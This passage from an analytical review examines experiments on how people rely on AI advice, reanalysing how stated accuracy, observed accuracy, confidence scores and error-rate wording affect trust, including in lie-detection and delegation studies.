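The labels helped participants avoid bad systems in all three markets. Erlei and colleagues describe the shares for six and nine bad systems as 15 and 55 points too high, but their benchmark seems to be the bad systems with high labels as a share of all ten systems. Their Bayes formula gives the share among only the systems with high labels, which is 33.3% and 75%. By that standard, participants with six bad systems used the labels about as well as possible, and those with nine were about ten points off. The 5.5% is lower than participants should be able to reach with the label alone, so some other cue may have helped.

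Participants were much worse at deciding whether to delegate at all. Erlei and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies, that people are right about 55% of the time on these tasks. Someone with that accuracy should delegate every decision when three systems are bad and none when nine are, with or without labels. When six are bad, they should delegate only if there are labels, because choosing a system with a high label would give 65% accuracy, compared with 45% for choosing without labels.

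Labels had no significant effect on how often participants delegated in any of the three markets. With and without labels combined, participants delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They were right to delegate less as the number of bad systems rose, but they should have cut back much more. The labels still raised earnings by the equivalent of 1.2 more correct answers in ten with three bad systems and 0.8 with six, because participants who delegated chose better systems. With nine bad systems, the gain was not significant.

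Participants without labels did not significantly improve their estimates of how many systems were bad, even after getting feedback on 30 decisions. They overestimated the number when three of the ten systems were bad and underestimated it when six or nine were.

Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems and one good one, but they also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good one with certainty. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always used the good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence and a wish to stay in control as possible reasons.

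A bad system in this market was worse than a coin toss, which is rare in real products. With milder failures, users would lose less by choosing badly, but they would also learn less from 30 rounds of feedback about which systems to avoid.

### Accuracy, risk of error and warnings

A developer can describe the same model as 80% correct or 20% wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested whether the choice matters. They asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. The patient was ill if one colour was in the majority and healthy if the other was. For 60 pictures, the students also saw an AI's recommendation. The AI was wrong on all ten pictures with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right on the other 50.

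One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read no figure. On the ten pictures where the AI was wrong, the "20% wrong" group made errors 13% of the time, the "80% correct" group 20%, and the group given no figure 29%. All three groups then classified 25 more pictures without the AI. On the type of picture the AI had always got wrong, their error rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, in the same order.

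Vicente and Matute conclude that people should hear about the risk of error instead of the accuracy. In the second half of the AI-assisted task, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group with no figure, while the "80% correct" group did not. This pattern fits their advice, but the difference between the two groups with a figure was far from significant (p = 0.997). The experiment therefore gives better evidence for stating a figure than for stating it as an error rate.

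Earlier findings on wording also conflict. According to Vicente and Matute, a 2005 study by Lacson and colleagues found that the wording changed how people used an aid for spotting letters. Kim and Song, in studies published in 2020 and 2023, found no difference between stating an 80% accuracy rate and stating a 20% error rate. Compared with giving no figure, stating either one lowered trust and made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations. Participants may have assumed that an AI with no stated accuracy was right more than 80% of the time.

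A warning without a number had a less consistent effect. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, with 198 people, those who read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes made errors on about 17% of the pictures where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% for those who read no warning. When a third experiment repeated the comparison with 165 people, the rates were 32% and 35%, which did not differ significantly. Another 78 people in that experiment did the task without the AI and made errors on 4% of the same pictures.

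What users see of a model's record may matter more than any introduction, but this is hard to measure. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to a skin-cancer model and one of five sets of 15 cases, without revealing the true diagnoses. They measured how far each person's ratings were from the model's actual performance on the cases that person saw. The set of cases explained much more of the variation in this gap than the introduction did.

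That result is partly due to the model's performance differing between the sets, since the gap would have differed even if everyone had given the same ratings. Ventura and colleagues also found that ratings did not get closer to the model's performance over the 15 cases.

Vicente and Matute's students formed an impression of the AI's accuracy without feedback on its recommendations, probably because the task was easy enough for them to spot its mistakes. The AI's actual error rate was 16.7%. The "20% wrong" group estimated it at 27%, the "80% correct" group at 35% and the group with no figure at 22%. The group with no figure had the best estimate but followed the AI's wrong advice most often. All the mistakes were on one type of picture, which the students could not have learned from an overall error rate.

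## Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence shown together

People who know a model's stated accuracy and have seen its record usually also see a confidence score beside each new prediction. Rechkemmer and Yin gave all three kinds of information to 1,224 American workers on Mechanical Turk, using the speed-dating task from the earlier experiments by Yin and colleagues.

Each signal had two levels, which made eight groups of 138 to 163 people. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. It got 11 or 19 of the first 20 dates right, for an observed accuracy of 55% or 95%. Its confidence scores were all between 0.5 and 0.8 for half the participants and between 0.8 and 1 for the other half.

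On each date, participants made their own guess, then saw the model's prediction with its confidence score and a reminder of its stated accuracy. They then gave a final answer and estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely the model was to be right. After 20 dates, they learned how many the model had got right and how many they had got right on their own, but not which ones. For the last 20 dates, the model's observed accuracy appeared beside its stated accuracy and confidence score. At the end, participants rated their trust in the model in each half from 1 to 10.

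The predictions and scores came from four real models. Rechkemmer and Yin chose the last 20 dates so that all four models made the same predictions on them, and 16 of those predictions were right. All eight groups therefore judged the same predictions in the second half but saw different numbers beside them.

### Effects on belief, reliance and reported trust

The table shows how much each measure rose in the second half when a signal was at its higher level. The unit is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

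| Measure | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in the predictions | 0.56 (0.44 to 0.67) | 0.27 (0.16 to 0.38) | 0.45 (0.33 to 0.57) |
| Final answers that agreed with the model | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.26) | 0.35 (0.23 to 0.46) |
| Switch fraction | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.31) | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.88) |
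| Reported trust | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.14) | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 0.77 (0.64 to 0.90) |

Confidence had the largest effect on belief and no detectable effect on anything else. The experiment was big enough to rule out a large effect of confidence on reliance. In the first half, a difference of 5.5 percentage points in the switch fraction corresponded to a *d* of 0.17. If individuals varied about as much in the second half, the top of the interval for confidence (0.15) corresponds to only about five points, while the 0.75 for observed accuracy corresponds to about 24 points.

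The size of each effect also depends on how far apart the signal's two levels were. The gap was 40 points for observed accuracy, 30 for stated accuracy and about 25 for confidence, if the scores centred on the middle of each band. Dividing each effect by its gap leaves the order of the signals unchanged for switching. For belief, it increases confidence's lead, with a point of confidence having at least twice the effect of a point of either kind of accuracy.

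Confidence may have had a little influence on reliance before participants saw the model's record. Rechkemmer and Yin analysed the first 20 dates separately for the groups whose model got 11 right and those whose model got 19 right, because the predictions differed between these groups. Higher confidence raised agreement by 0.12 in one analysis and 0.16 in the other, and both intervals just included zero. Because the two analyses covered different people, their estimates can be averaged, which gives 0.14 with an interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.25. Stated accuracy raised agreement by about the same amount (0.16), but it affected switching more than confidence did (0.24 against 0.10), and only stated accuracy affected reported trust.

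Later papers summarise these results in conflicting ways. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) write that confidence had "minimal impact on trust". In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) write that all three indicators "positively influenced trust". Both are partly right, because whether an indicator affected trust depends on which of the four measures counts as trust.

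### How the signals changed each other's effects

Stated accuracy increased switching and reported trust only when the model's observed accuracy was high. Rechkemmer and Yin report that the effect of stated accuracy on switching was 0.41 larger when observed accuracy was 95% than when it was 55%. Since the average effect was 0.19, it must have been about 0.4 at 95% and about zero at 55%.

Yin and colleagues had seen signs of the same asymmetry but could not test it directly, because their groups judged different dates. In this study, everyone judged the same dates in the second half.

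Confidence and stated accuracy reinforced each other only in their effect on belief. A higher confidence score raised belief more when the model's stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%, as expected from the research on expert panels. But the evidence is weak, since the interval for the second half runs from 0.003 to 0.46.

According to the calibration hypothesis, a high confidence score should lower reported trust after a poor record but not after a good one. In this experiment, the effect of confidence on reported trust differed between the two records by only about 0.2, judging from Rechkemmer and Yin's figures, and the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). If the difference went in the predicted direction, high scores lowered reported trust by about 0.1 after the poor record and raised it by about 0.1 after the good one. Both effects are far smaller than the record's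 own effect of 0.77.

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory found a clearer loss of trust in overconfident models. Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure about that?*, had participants work with several image-classification models that differed in accuracy and confidence. In most comparisons, participants had less trust in models with low accuracy and high confidence, and took longer and performed worse with them. Harris, Capiola and colleagues report in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* that novices in an earlier experiment by the group rated inaccurate but confident models as the least trustworthy.

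The difference may come from how visible the mistakes were. In Harris and colleagues' task, participants see 15 pictures of animals at once, with the model's label under each. A green border means confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow one means less, so a dog labelled "cat" in a green border is easy to recognise as a confident mistake. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants learned only that the model had got nine dates wrong, so they could not identify a particular confident mistake.

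Participants in the picture task may have marked the confident, inaccurate model down for being unhelpful rather than for being overconfident. They had 18 seconds to find and correct the wrong labels, and yellow borders on the mistakes would have shown them where to look.

### Why confidence changed belief but not reliance

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. The wording on the screen may have encouraged this, because it described the confidence score as what "the model believes". An experiment could test the idea by swapping the descriptions. It would tell one group that the developers estimate the model's accuracy at 90%, and that 170 of 200 past predictions with this confidence score were right. If people rely on whichever number sounds like a count, confidence should affect switching in this group more than stated accuracy does.

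*Why not both?* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. Its 112 participants used a model to help them predict whether people earned more than $100,000. Those who saw a confidence score with each prediction reported relying on the model 19% more when the score was high. Another group saw both the confidence score and the model's *recall* for each income class, which is the share of people in that class whom the model identifies correctly. This group's reported reliance hardly varied with the confidence score.

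Recall also seemed to affect which predictions people followed. The model's recall was 91% for people who earned less than $100,000. When participants were unsure but the model was confident that someone earned less than that, those who saw the recall figure switched to the model's answer 89% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the confidence score. Those who saw the recall figure may have misread it, since 91% recall does not mean that 91% of the model's "less than $100,000" predictions are right.

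These results fit the idea that people rely on a counted figure instead of an estimate when they see both. However, another group saw explanations of the predictions along with the confidence scores and recall, and their reported trust again rose with confidence. Each group had only about 28 people, and *Why not both?* reports the switching rates without a statistical test.

Another of Rechkemmer and Yin's explanations is that people may follow a prediction only when their belief that it is correct passes a threshold. In a yes-or-no task with a bonus for correct answers, the sensible threshold is 50%, so a higher score should change an answer only if it moves belief across that point.

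A threshold alone can't explain the full pattern. Observed accuracy raised average belief less than confidence did (0.45 against 0.56), but it raised switching far more (0.75 against 0.04). A threshold could produce both results only if observed accuracy changed belief mainly on dates where belief was close to 50%, and confidence changed it mainly on other dates. Rechkemmer and Yin recorded belief on every date, so they could check this by analyzing separately the dates where the participant and the model initially disagreed. A new experiment that asked for belief before the final answer would be a better test, because participants who have already chosen may adjust their stated belief to match their choice.

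The last explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. Participants saw a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the prediction was right, and soon afterwards had to estimate that chance on the same scale. If anchoring produced the whole effect, the confidence score may hardly have influenced what they believed. Researchers could test this by letting participants choose between a bet on the model's prediction and a lottery with known odds. Anchoring on the score should matter less there, because participants don't have to name a probability.

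Anchoring of this kind can't explain every effect of confidence. In their logic-puzzle experiment, Fregosi and colleagues expressed the AI's confidence in words, so participants had no number to copy when they rated the usefulness of its advice from 1 to 4. They still rated high-confidence advice higher on average (2.48) than low-confidence advice (1.87).

### Confidence that varies from case to case

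All three explanations assume that people did not use the confidence scores to decide when to follow the model, but the experiment does not show that. Each participant saw only one band of scores, so the comparison shows whether people follow a model more when it is generally more confident, but not whether they follow it more on the predictions it is surer of.

Suppose participants switch to the model's answer in 60% of disagreements when its confidence score is in the upper half of the scores they have seen, and in 40% when it is in the lower half. A group shown scores from 0.5 to 0.8 and a group shown scores from 0.8 to 1 will both switch about half the time. There will be no difference between the groups, even though participants in both switch more often when the score is higher.

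Judging scores this way would also be sensible, because under the log-odds rule a score matters only through its likelihood ratio, and adding 0.2 to every score leaves each prediction's ratio unchanged. The general level of the scores can still be a clue to the model's accuracy, but participants in the second half had two accuracy figures to judge that from.

Following the model's higher-confidence predictions would have helped participants at least a little. Across the 40 dates, the correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 for the four models. Rechkemmer and Yin have the confidence score and participants' answers for every date, so they could check whether individual participants switched more often when the score was higher, but their published analyses compare only the groups.

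Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, varied the model's confidence from case to case. Their 72 participants used census data from 1994 to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Each participant judged 40 people, eight from each of five bands of model confidence (50–60%, 60–70% and so on up to 100%). Only half the participants saw the confidence scores.

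Participants who saw the model's confidence scores used its answer considerably more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see the scores used it about equally often at every level of confidence. The group without scores is a necessary comparison because confident predictions may also be about easier cases, where people might agree with the model anyway. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to delegate a case to the model before seeing its prediction. Their final accuracy did not improve, probably because people and the model tended to struggle with the same cases.

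So Rechkemmer and Yin's participants did not follow a generally confident model more, while Zhang and colleagues' participants did follow a model's more confident predictions more. Both can be true, but the two experiments also differed in other ways:

| | Rechkemmer and Yin | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores each participant saw | 0.5–0.8 or 0.8–1 | 50–100% |
| How the screen described a score | What the model "believes" | How often out of 10 the model is right on similar people |
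| Stated accuracy | 60% or 90%, on every screen | None |
| Observed accuracy | One summary after 20 dates | A summary after practice, then the result of every case |
| Participants | 1,224 | 72 |

How the score is described may matter most. Zhang and colleagues made confidence sound like a count, so a preference for facts over estimates could also explain why confidence affected reliance in their experiment. They also checked that the scores were well calibrated, and participants saw the result of each case, so they had a chance to learn that high scores deserved more reliance.

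Stating a model's accuracy does not seem to remove the effect of its confidence on people. In Cau and Spano (2025), *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people decided whether to approve eight loan applications. Most had help from a model with a stated accuracy of 83%. The model's confidence was high on four applications and low on the other four, and people agreed with it significantly more often when its confidence was high. This did not help them, because the model was right on only two of the four high-confidence predictions but on three of the four low-confidence ones.

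This evidence is weaker than Zhang and colleagues' because everyone saw the same eight applications with the same scores, and people may have agreed with the model on some of them whatever its score. The low scores, which ranged from 9% to 43%, were also odd. If a yes-or-no answer has only a 9% chance of being right, the model should give the opposite answer. Cau and Spano calculated the scores from a measure of uncertainty, not as the chance of being right, but participants could easily have read 9% as a warning that the model was almost certainly wrong.

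Changing the displayed numbers can also affect people's decisions without affecting their reported trust. Nizri and colleagues showed 150 people 20 rain forecasts each and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. The researchers relied on *prospect theory*, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Under the version they used, people treat a displayed 90% as about 79%. To compensate, the researchers made the calibrated probabilities more extreme for one group.

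This group's decisions followed the forecasts more closely than the decisions of people who saw ordinary calibrated or uncalibrated probabilities, but reported trust was about the same in every group. Part of the closer match may be a statistical effect, because more widely spread probabilities tend to produce a higher correlation. The similar levels of trust fit Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that reported trust changes little with the probabilities a model gives.

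An experiment could separate the two kinds of variation by using overlapping ranges of confidence scores. One group would see scores from 0.5 to 0.8 and another from 0.7 to 1, and both would sometimes see the same prediction with a score of 0.75. If people judge a score against the others they have seen, the first group should follow that prediction more often, because 0.75 is high for their model.

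### Whether 20 cases deserved so much weight

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants may have been irrational to rely so heavily on observed accuracy from only 20 cases. This is a reasonable general warning. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, for example, people gave a record of 16 out of 20 far more weight than it deserved. But the records in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment were much more extreme.

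For a model that gets 19 of 20 right, the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 99%. For the clerk, who got 11 of 20 right, it runs from 34% to 74%. The intervals do not overlap, so 20 cases were enough to distinguish these records.

In half the groups, the record also differed greatly from the stated accuracy. Some of these groups, like the clerk, saw a stated accuracy of 90% and a record of 11 correct out of 20. The others saw a stated accuracy of 60% and a record of 19 out of 20. A model that is right 60% of the time would do that well in about one of every 1,900 sets of 20. The table uses the same calculation as for the clerk's short record, which assumes the user starts out 90% sure that the stated accuracy applies to these cases.

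| Stated accuracy | Estimate after 11 of 20 | Estimate after 19 of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 88% |
| 90% | 55% | 90% |

The better record raises the estimate by 28 or 35 points, while the higher stated accuracy changes it by five points at most. By this standard, participants were right to give the record more weight than the stated accuracy. If anything, they gave the stated accuracy too much weight after the good record. The two estimates in the right-hand column are almost equal, but participants whose model had a stated accuracy of 90% switched to its answers noticeably more often than those whose model had a stated accuracy of 60%.

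They also had good reason to doubt some of the confidence scores. A well-calibrated model whose scores are all at least 0.8 has at most a 1% chance of getting 11 or fewer of 20 predictions right. People who saw high scores and a poor record could reasonably conclude that the scores were too high and pay little attention to their general level, although the higher scores might still have indicated which predictions were more likely to be right.

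The feedback screen also showed participants their own accuracy, which gave them another reason to respond strongly to the model's record. On average, they had been right on 54% of the first 20 dates, so a model with a record of 55% looked about as accurate as they were, and one with a record of 95% looked far better. Yin and colleagues had already found signs that people make this comparison. Part of the effect of observed accuracy may therefore come from what participants learned about their own accuracy.

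The poor record misled people. On the last 20 dates, the model was right 80% of the time and participants' own first guesses were right 63% of the time, so people who had seen a record of 55% would have done better to follow the model more. But the researchers had chosen the first 20 dates to produce that record. Participants could not have known it was unrepresentative, so relying on the best evidence they had was not irrational.

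### Low stakes, lay users and small models

None of the later experiments described here repeats Rechkemmer and Yin's design with all three signals. Ahn and colleagues ran the closest follow-up on the speed-dating task, in two experiments with 1,511 participants in total. They compared the effect of seeing the actual outcome of each date, which only some participants were shown, with the effect of seeing explanations of the AI's predictions.

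Seeing the results increased reliance more, and more consistently, than seeing explanations did. The findings were similar on two recruitment websites and with two versions of the screen. They support the idea that people respond strongly to a model's observed performance. But Ahn and colleagues did not vary how good the results were, so their experiments do not show how far reliance would fall after poor ones.

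The extra reliance improved participants' accuracy only a little. Participants gave their answers as probabilities, and those who saw results sometimes moved past the AI's answer or away from it. When people followed the AI and then learned that their own first answer had been better, they trusted the AI much less on later dates. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw only a total, so they could not react to individual mistakes. Observed accuracy might affect people differently if they see each error as it happens.

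The stakes were also low. Rechkemmer and Yin paid participants $1.50 for taking part, plus $1 if their final answer on one randomly chosen date was right. With 40 dates, each correct answer was worth 2.5 cents on average. People may study a confidence score more carefully when a mistake would cost them money or harm a patient, and Rechkemmer and Yin warn against applying the results to such decisions. They also warn that data scientists or experts in the task might respond differently.

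The models were small classifiers: a neural network, a random forest, a naive Bayes classifier and a support vector machine. Each answered the same yes-or-no question every time, so one accuracy figure could cover all its predictions. Participants always gave their own answer before seeing the model's, which may have made them less willing to change it. Rechkemmer and Yin tested only two fairly extreme levels of each signal. They point out that confidence might matter more when observed accuracy is less extreme, such as 80%, because people then have less reason either to follow the model nearly always or to ignore it.

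## Accuracy and confidence in a lie-detection experiment

People may treat an accusation of lying, such as a model's label that an insurance claim is fraudulent, differently from a forecast about a speed date. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2026) tested how people use the stated accuracy and confidence of an AI lie detector in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. Rechkemmer and Yin, whose participants each saw only one band of confidence scores, had found that confidence affected belief but not reliance. In this experiment, every participant saw confidence vary from case to case.

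### The lie detector and the slider

Participants read ten short accounts of personal experiences, such as surgery or a car accident. Half the accounts contained lies. Each came with a reason its author might have lied, such as a larger insurance payout, and with a prediction from an AI lie detector. The lie detector was fictitious. The researchers told one group that it was 54% accurate and the other that it was 89% accurate, then used their knowledge of which accounts were true to generate predictions that were right at those rates.

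Each prediction appeared as a position on a slider from 0 (lie) to 100 (truth). A position near 50 meant that the model had little confidence in either answer, and one near either end meant that it had very high confidence. Participants saw two predictions at each of five levels of confidence, from "indecisive" to "very confident". They gave their own answers on an identical slider, which started at 50, and did not record an answer before seeing the model's prediction.

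Loconte and colleagues recruited 493 people and excluded 120, leaving 373. Most of those excluded had either failed to set a slider where the instructions asked (66 people) or could not recall the model's accuracy (52).

Before the experiment, the researchers registered a hypothesis. With the accurate model, they expected participants' answers to be closer to high-confidence predictions than to low-confidence ones. With the weak model, they expected confidence to make no difference, because its predictions were poor at every confidence level.

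The researchers found instead that people's answers lay further from the model's predictions when the model was more confident. From the lowest to the highest confidence level, the average gap between answer and prediction shifted 26 points towards "truth" for accusations of lying and 25 points towards "lie" for predictions of truth. The size of the gap, regardless of direction, grew with confidence for accusations but not significantly for predictions of truth. The researchers concluded that people resist confident predictions, above all confident accusations.

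Participants also did worse than the accurate model. The researchers used AUC to measure how well the answers separated true accounts from lies. Here, AUC is the chance that a true account is placed higher on the slider than a lie. People with the accurate model scored 0.76, and the model alone scored 0.90. People with the weak model scored 0.57, which was not significantly different from the model's own 0.54.

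Loconte and colleagues offer several reasons. People presume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious (*truth-default theory*). Falsely accusing someone has negative social consequences. People also overrate their own ability to spot lies. Even participants with the 89% model rated their own performance slightly above the model's on average, and those who thought they were better than the model tended to give answers further from its predictions (a correlation of 0.34). But they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated themselves highly because they had often disagreed with the model.

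### Why distance grows with confidence

The finding about confidence depends on measuring reliance by the distance between a participant's answer and the model's prediction. Loconte and colleagues don't work out how this distance changes when a person gives every prediction the same weight. Suppose someone would have answered 60 without the model and always moves halfway to its prediction. If the model predicts with low confidence that the author is lying, at 45, the person answers 52.5, 7.5 points from the prediction. If it predicts a lie with very high confidence, at 5, the person answers 32.5, 27.5 points away. The distance is almost four times as large in the second case, even though the person gave the prediction the same weight and came much closer to calling the author a liar.

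In general, if *w* is the weight a person gives to the model:

distance = (1 − *w*) × |answer without the model − prediction|

The distance between a person's answer and the model's prediction grows whenever the prediction moves away from what the person would have said without the model. Someone who ignores the model and always answers 50 is 5 points from a prediction of 45 and 45 points from a prediction of 5, so by this measure they look strongly averse to confident predictions.

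The answers themselves are more informative. For each combination of accuracy, confidence and verdict, Loconte and colleagues report the average gap between answer and prediction, in which a positive number means that the answer was closer to "truth". Adding this gap to the midpoint of the model's band gives the approximate average answer:

| Confidence | Accusation | Answer, 54% model | Answer, 89% model | Prediction of truth | Answer, 54% model | Answer, 89% model |
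| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indecisive | 45 | 51 | 53 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Poorly confident | 35.5 | 51 | 47 | 64.5 | 65 | 69 |
| Moderately confident | 25.5 | 47 | 40 | 74.5 | 64 | 71 |
| Confident | 15.5 | 43 | 41 | 84.5 | 72 | 76 |
| Very confident | 5 | 45 | 31 | 95 | 72 | 80 |

When the model was more confident, people's answers shifted further in the direction of its prediction. From indecisive to very confident accusations, the prediction moved 40 points towards "lie" and the average answer moved about 14 (plus or minus about four). Answers shifted by about the same amount towards "truth" when the model confidently predicted truth. In both cases, the gap between the prediction and the average answer grew because people followed the model only part of the way.

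Participants leaned furthest towards "lie" when the accurate model was most confident that a statement was a lie. A press account, *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026), misreads distance from the model's judgment as rejection in saying that participants "pushed back" more strongly the more confident the AI was that a statement was a lie.

The table also gives some support to the registered prediction, since confidence mattered more when the model was accurate. Averaged over the two kinds of verdict, the 40-point rise in confidence moved answers by about 19 points with the accurate model and about 9 with the weak one.

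The evidence for this difference is not very strong. The three-way interaction between accuracy, confidence and verdict, which tests for it, was significant among the 373 participants but not when the researchers added back the people they had excluded. The p-value was then about 0.02, judging from the test statistic, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.01. Adding these people back was bound to weaken any effect of stated accuracy, since 52 of them could not recall the accuracy they had been told.

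### The effect of stated accuracy

The finding that people followed the accurate model more holds despite the problem with distance. Both groups saw predictions from the same five bands, and people were randomly assigned to the groups, so a smaller distance does mean that people gave the model more weight. The finding also fits what Bhattacharya and colleagues found when they disclosed an AI's accuracy at detecting lies in game-show transcripts.

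Accusations and predictions of truth were about 49 points apart on average. Participants' answers to the two were about 20 points apart with the weak model, which corresponds to moving about 40% of the way toward the model's predictions. With the accurate model, their answers were about 29 points apart, or about 60% of the way.

The ideal answers would have differed far more. The researchers assigned confidence at random, so the accurate model was right 89% of the time whether its displayed confidence was low or high. Half the accounts were true, so the ideal answer was about 11 when this model predicted a lie and about 89 when it predicted the truth, a difference of 78 points. For the weak model, the ideal answers were 46 and 54, only 8 points apart. Participants relied far too little on the accurate model and somewhat too much on the weak one.

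Participants could not have known that the confidence scores were random, but those with the weak model had a reason to doubt them. If a position on the slider represents a probability, the model's average confidence was about 75%, much too high for a model that is right 54% of the time. The accurate model was underconfident by the same standard, and its users would have benefited from trusting its low-confidence predictions more than the scores suggested.

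The AUCs don't have the problem that distance has, because they depend only on the order of the answers. If everyone had started at 60 and moved halfway to every prediction, their answers would have had the same order as the model's predictions and the same AUC, 0.90. The drop to 0.76 must come from judgments that varied between accounts or between people and contained little information about who was lying.

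Loconte and colleagues infer from the drop that participants often reversed the model's verdict instead of just softening it, and a calculation supports this. If the model is right 89% of the time, then in about 79% of pairs of one true account and one lie (0.89 × 0.89), it scores the true account above 50 and the lie below 50. If every answer had stayed on the model's side of 50, the AUC could not have fallen much below 0.79, however participants changed their answers within each side. The score of 0.76 therefore suggests that some answers crossed 50, but it does not show that they did so more often when the model was confident.

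The share of accounts that people judged correctly depends on how many answers fell on the correct side of 50, which Loconte and colleagues do not report. An AUC of 0.76 doesn't mean that this share was 76%, although Setionago describes the AUC as a detection rate.

### Accusations and the presumption of honesty

People's answers were on average about 19 points from the model's accusations, but about 5 points from its predictions of truth. Confidence can't explain this gap, because the model used the same range of confidence for both verdicts. But the gap doesn't show that people gave accusations less weight. Someone who starts at 60 and always moves halfway toward the model's prediction would end up about 17 points from the average accusation and 7 from the average prediction of truth, because 60 is already closer to the average prediction of truth.

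A presumption of honesty could also explain why the gap grew with confidence for accusations but hardly at all for predictions of truth. Someone who would have answered 75 without the model is equally far from predictions of 55 and 95, but much further from an accusation of 5 than from one of 45.

An experiment with yes-or-no answers can help separate people's initial judgments from how much they change them. In von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, 2,040 people each judged whether one statement about somebody's weekend plans was a lie. They could earn £0.50 for a correct answer, and the person who wrote the statement lost money if accused of lying. Participants knew that half the statements were lies, but those without an algorithm called only 19% of the statements lies.

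Another group always saw the prediction of a lie-detection algorithm that was right 67% of the time. Members of this group agreed with 87% of its predictions of truth but only 40% of its accusations. Without the algorithm, about 81% would have answered "truth", so most of those who agreed with a prediction of truth did not need persuading. The gap between the two agreement rates therefore does not by itself show strong resistance to accusations.

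Comparison with the group that had no algorithm gives an estimate of how many people changed their minds. An accusation by the algorithm raised the share who answered "lie" from 19% to 40%, so it changed the answers of about 26% of the people who would otherwise have answered "truth". A prediction of truth lowered that share from 19% to 13%, so it changed the answers of about 32% of the people who would otherwise have answered "lie". The second estimate is very rough because so few people would have answered "lie" without the algorithm, so the figures don't clearly show that accusations were less persuasive.

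A second comparison uses only people who asked for the prediction. In one group, anyone could buy it for £0.05, and about a third did. These buyers agreed with 85% of the predictions of a lie and 94% of the predictions of truth. In another group, about as many people asked for the prediction, but the researchers withheld it, and 28% of these people answered "lie". Compared with them, a prediction of a lie changed about 79% of the answers that would otherwise have been "truth", and a prediction of truth changed about 80% of those that would otherwise have been "lie".

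These estimates assume that, without the algorithm, people would have accused the statements it flagged about as often as the statements it cleared. This is plausible because people could hardly tell lies from truths. If so, the reluctance to accuse affects what people would say without the algorithm more than the weight they give its verdict. Truth-default theory predicts this pattern. The consequences of accusing someone could also produce it, especially in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, where accusations cost the people who wrote the statements money. Loconte and colleagues' participants had no reason to think an accusation would have consequences for anyone, and they earned no bonus for being right.

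People sometimes accept a machine's unfavourable verdict. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was wrong, as the work deserved either 8 or 2, depending on the group. The teachers could see which of the five answers were correct. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

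When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague (1.6 points against 1.4). After statistical adjustments, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the distance among teachers who thought a colleague gave the mark. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Distance is a fair measure here because the teachers being compared saw the same mark on the same work, and only the label differed.

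Reluctance to accuse may still matter in lie detection, because a low mark isn't an accusation of lying and the teachers could check it against the work itself. But the effect of an unfavourable verdict seems to depend on the task. The insurance clerk might presume claimants are honest and still move as far towards a prediction of fraud as towards one of honesty.

### Measuring weight instead of distance

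Loconte and colleagues asked whether people give less weight to more confident predictions. The question remains open because the answer depends on what participants would have said without the model. If they would have answered 60 on average, the weight they gave the weak model's accusations fell from about 0.61 at the lowest confidence level to 0.28 at the highest, while the weight they gave the accurate model's accusations stayed near one half.

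| Average answer without the model | Weak model, indecisive to very confident | Accurate model, indecisive to very confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | 0.42 to 0.21 | 0.22 to 0.47 |
| 60 | 0.61 to 0.28 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 65 | 0.71 to 0.34 | 0.61 to 0.56 |

Under all three assumptions, people gave the weak model's very confident accusations about half the weight of its indecisive ones. So they may really have resisted confident accusations from a model they knew was poor, which would have been sensible. For the accurate model, whether very confident accusations got more or less weight than indecisive ones depends on the assumption. The weights for indecisive accusations are especially uncertain because a prediction of 45 is close to the assumed starting points, so a small error in the average answer changes the weight a lot.

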